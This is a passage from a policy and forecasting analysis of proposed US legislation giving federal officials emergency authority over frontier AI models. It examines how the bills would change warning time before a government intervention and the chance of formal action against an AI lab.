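A developer could shorten this by asking for a hearing on the first day. The Secretary would then have to rule by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse on day 37. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

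The bill would help much less with warning before the order. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the bill sets no minimum period and lets the Secretary skip this step by stating in writing that the danger is too close. The notice goes to the company, and no one is required to tell the public. The provisional order need not be published either, because the publication requirement covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift them. A forecasting question that relies on official publication could therefore have the wrong answer for up to 45 days after the order. The similar gap in the H20 case was six days.

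The new signals would also mostly reach officials. An outside verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This might make the government less likely to be surprised, which would help if surprise caused the June improvisation. But forecasters would see the referral only if somebody leaked it.

The bill's largest effect may be on which actions happen. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, the June directive would have had trouble meeting that standard. Officials could still cite a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence or supply chain risk, so a forecaster should expect some orders to rely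 on those grounds instead.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing would probably lengthen warning time more than any other change, because each release would need a government decision and customers would rarely lose a model they already used. The government would usually refuse or delay a release instead. But the gain for outsiders depends on whether applications are public. If they aren't, customers would see only that a launch hadn't happened.

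The SAFE AI Act could at first reduce the warning before an intervention. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, alongside due process and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before release. Hashim and colleagues point out that the power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. During that period the government would have a new way to act abruptly but little of the testing that might make its actions easier to predict.

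None of this should move a forecast for 2027 very far yet. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Congress can move quickly, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that *FRONTIER* went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. But Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that one of the bills becomes law early enough to matter, and thinks it would cut the yearly chance of a formal action against an average lab from 23% to 15%, the weighted average is 21%. A law might equally raise the chance, because officials who now hesitate over a doubtful legal basis would have a clear one.
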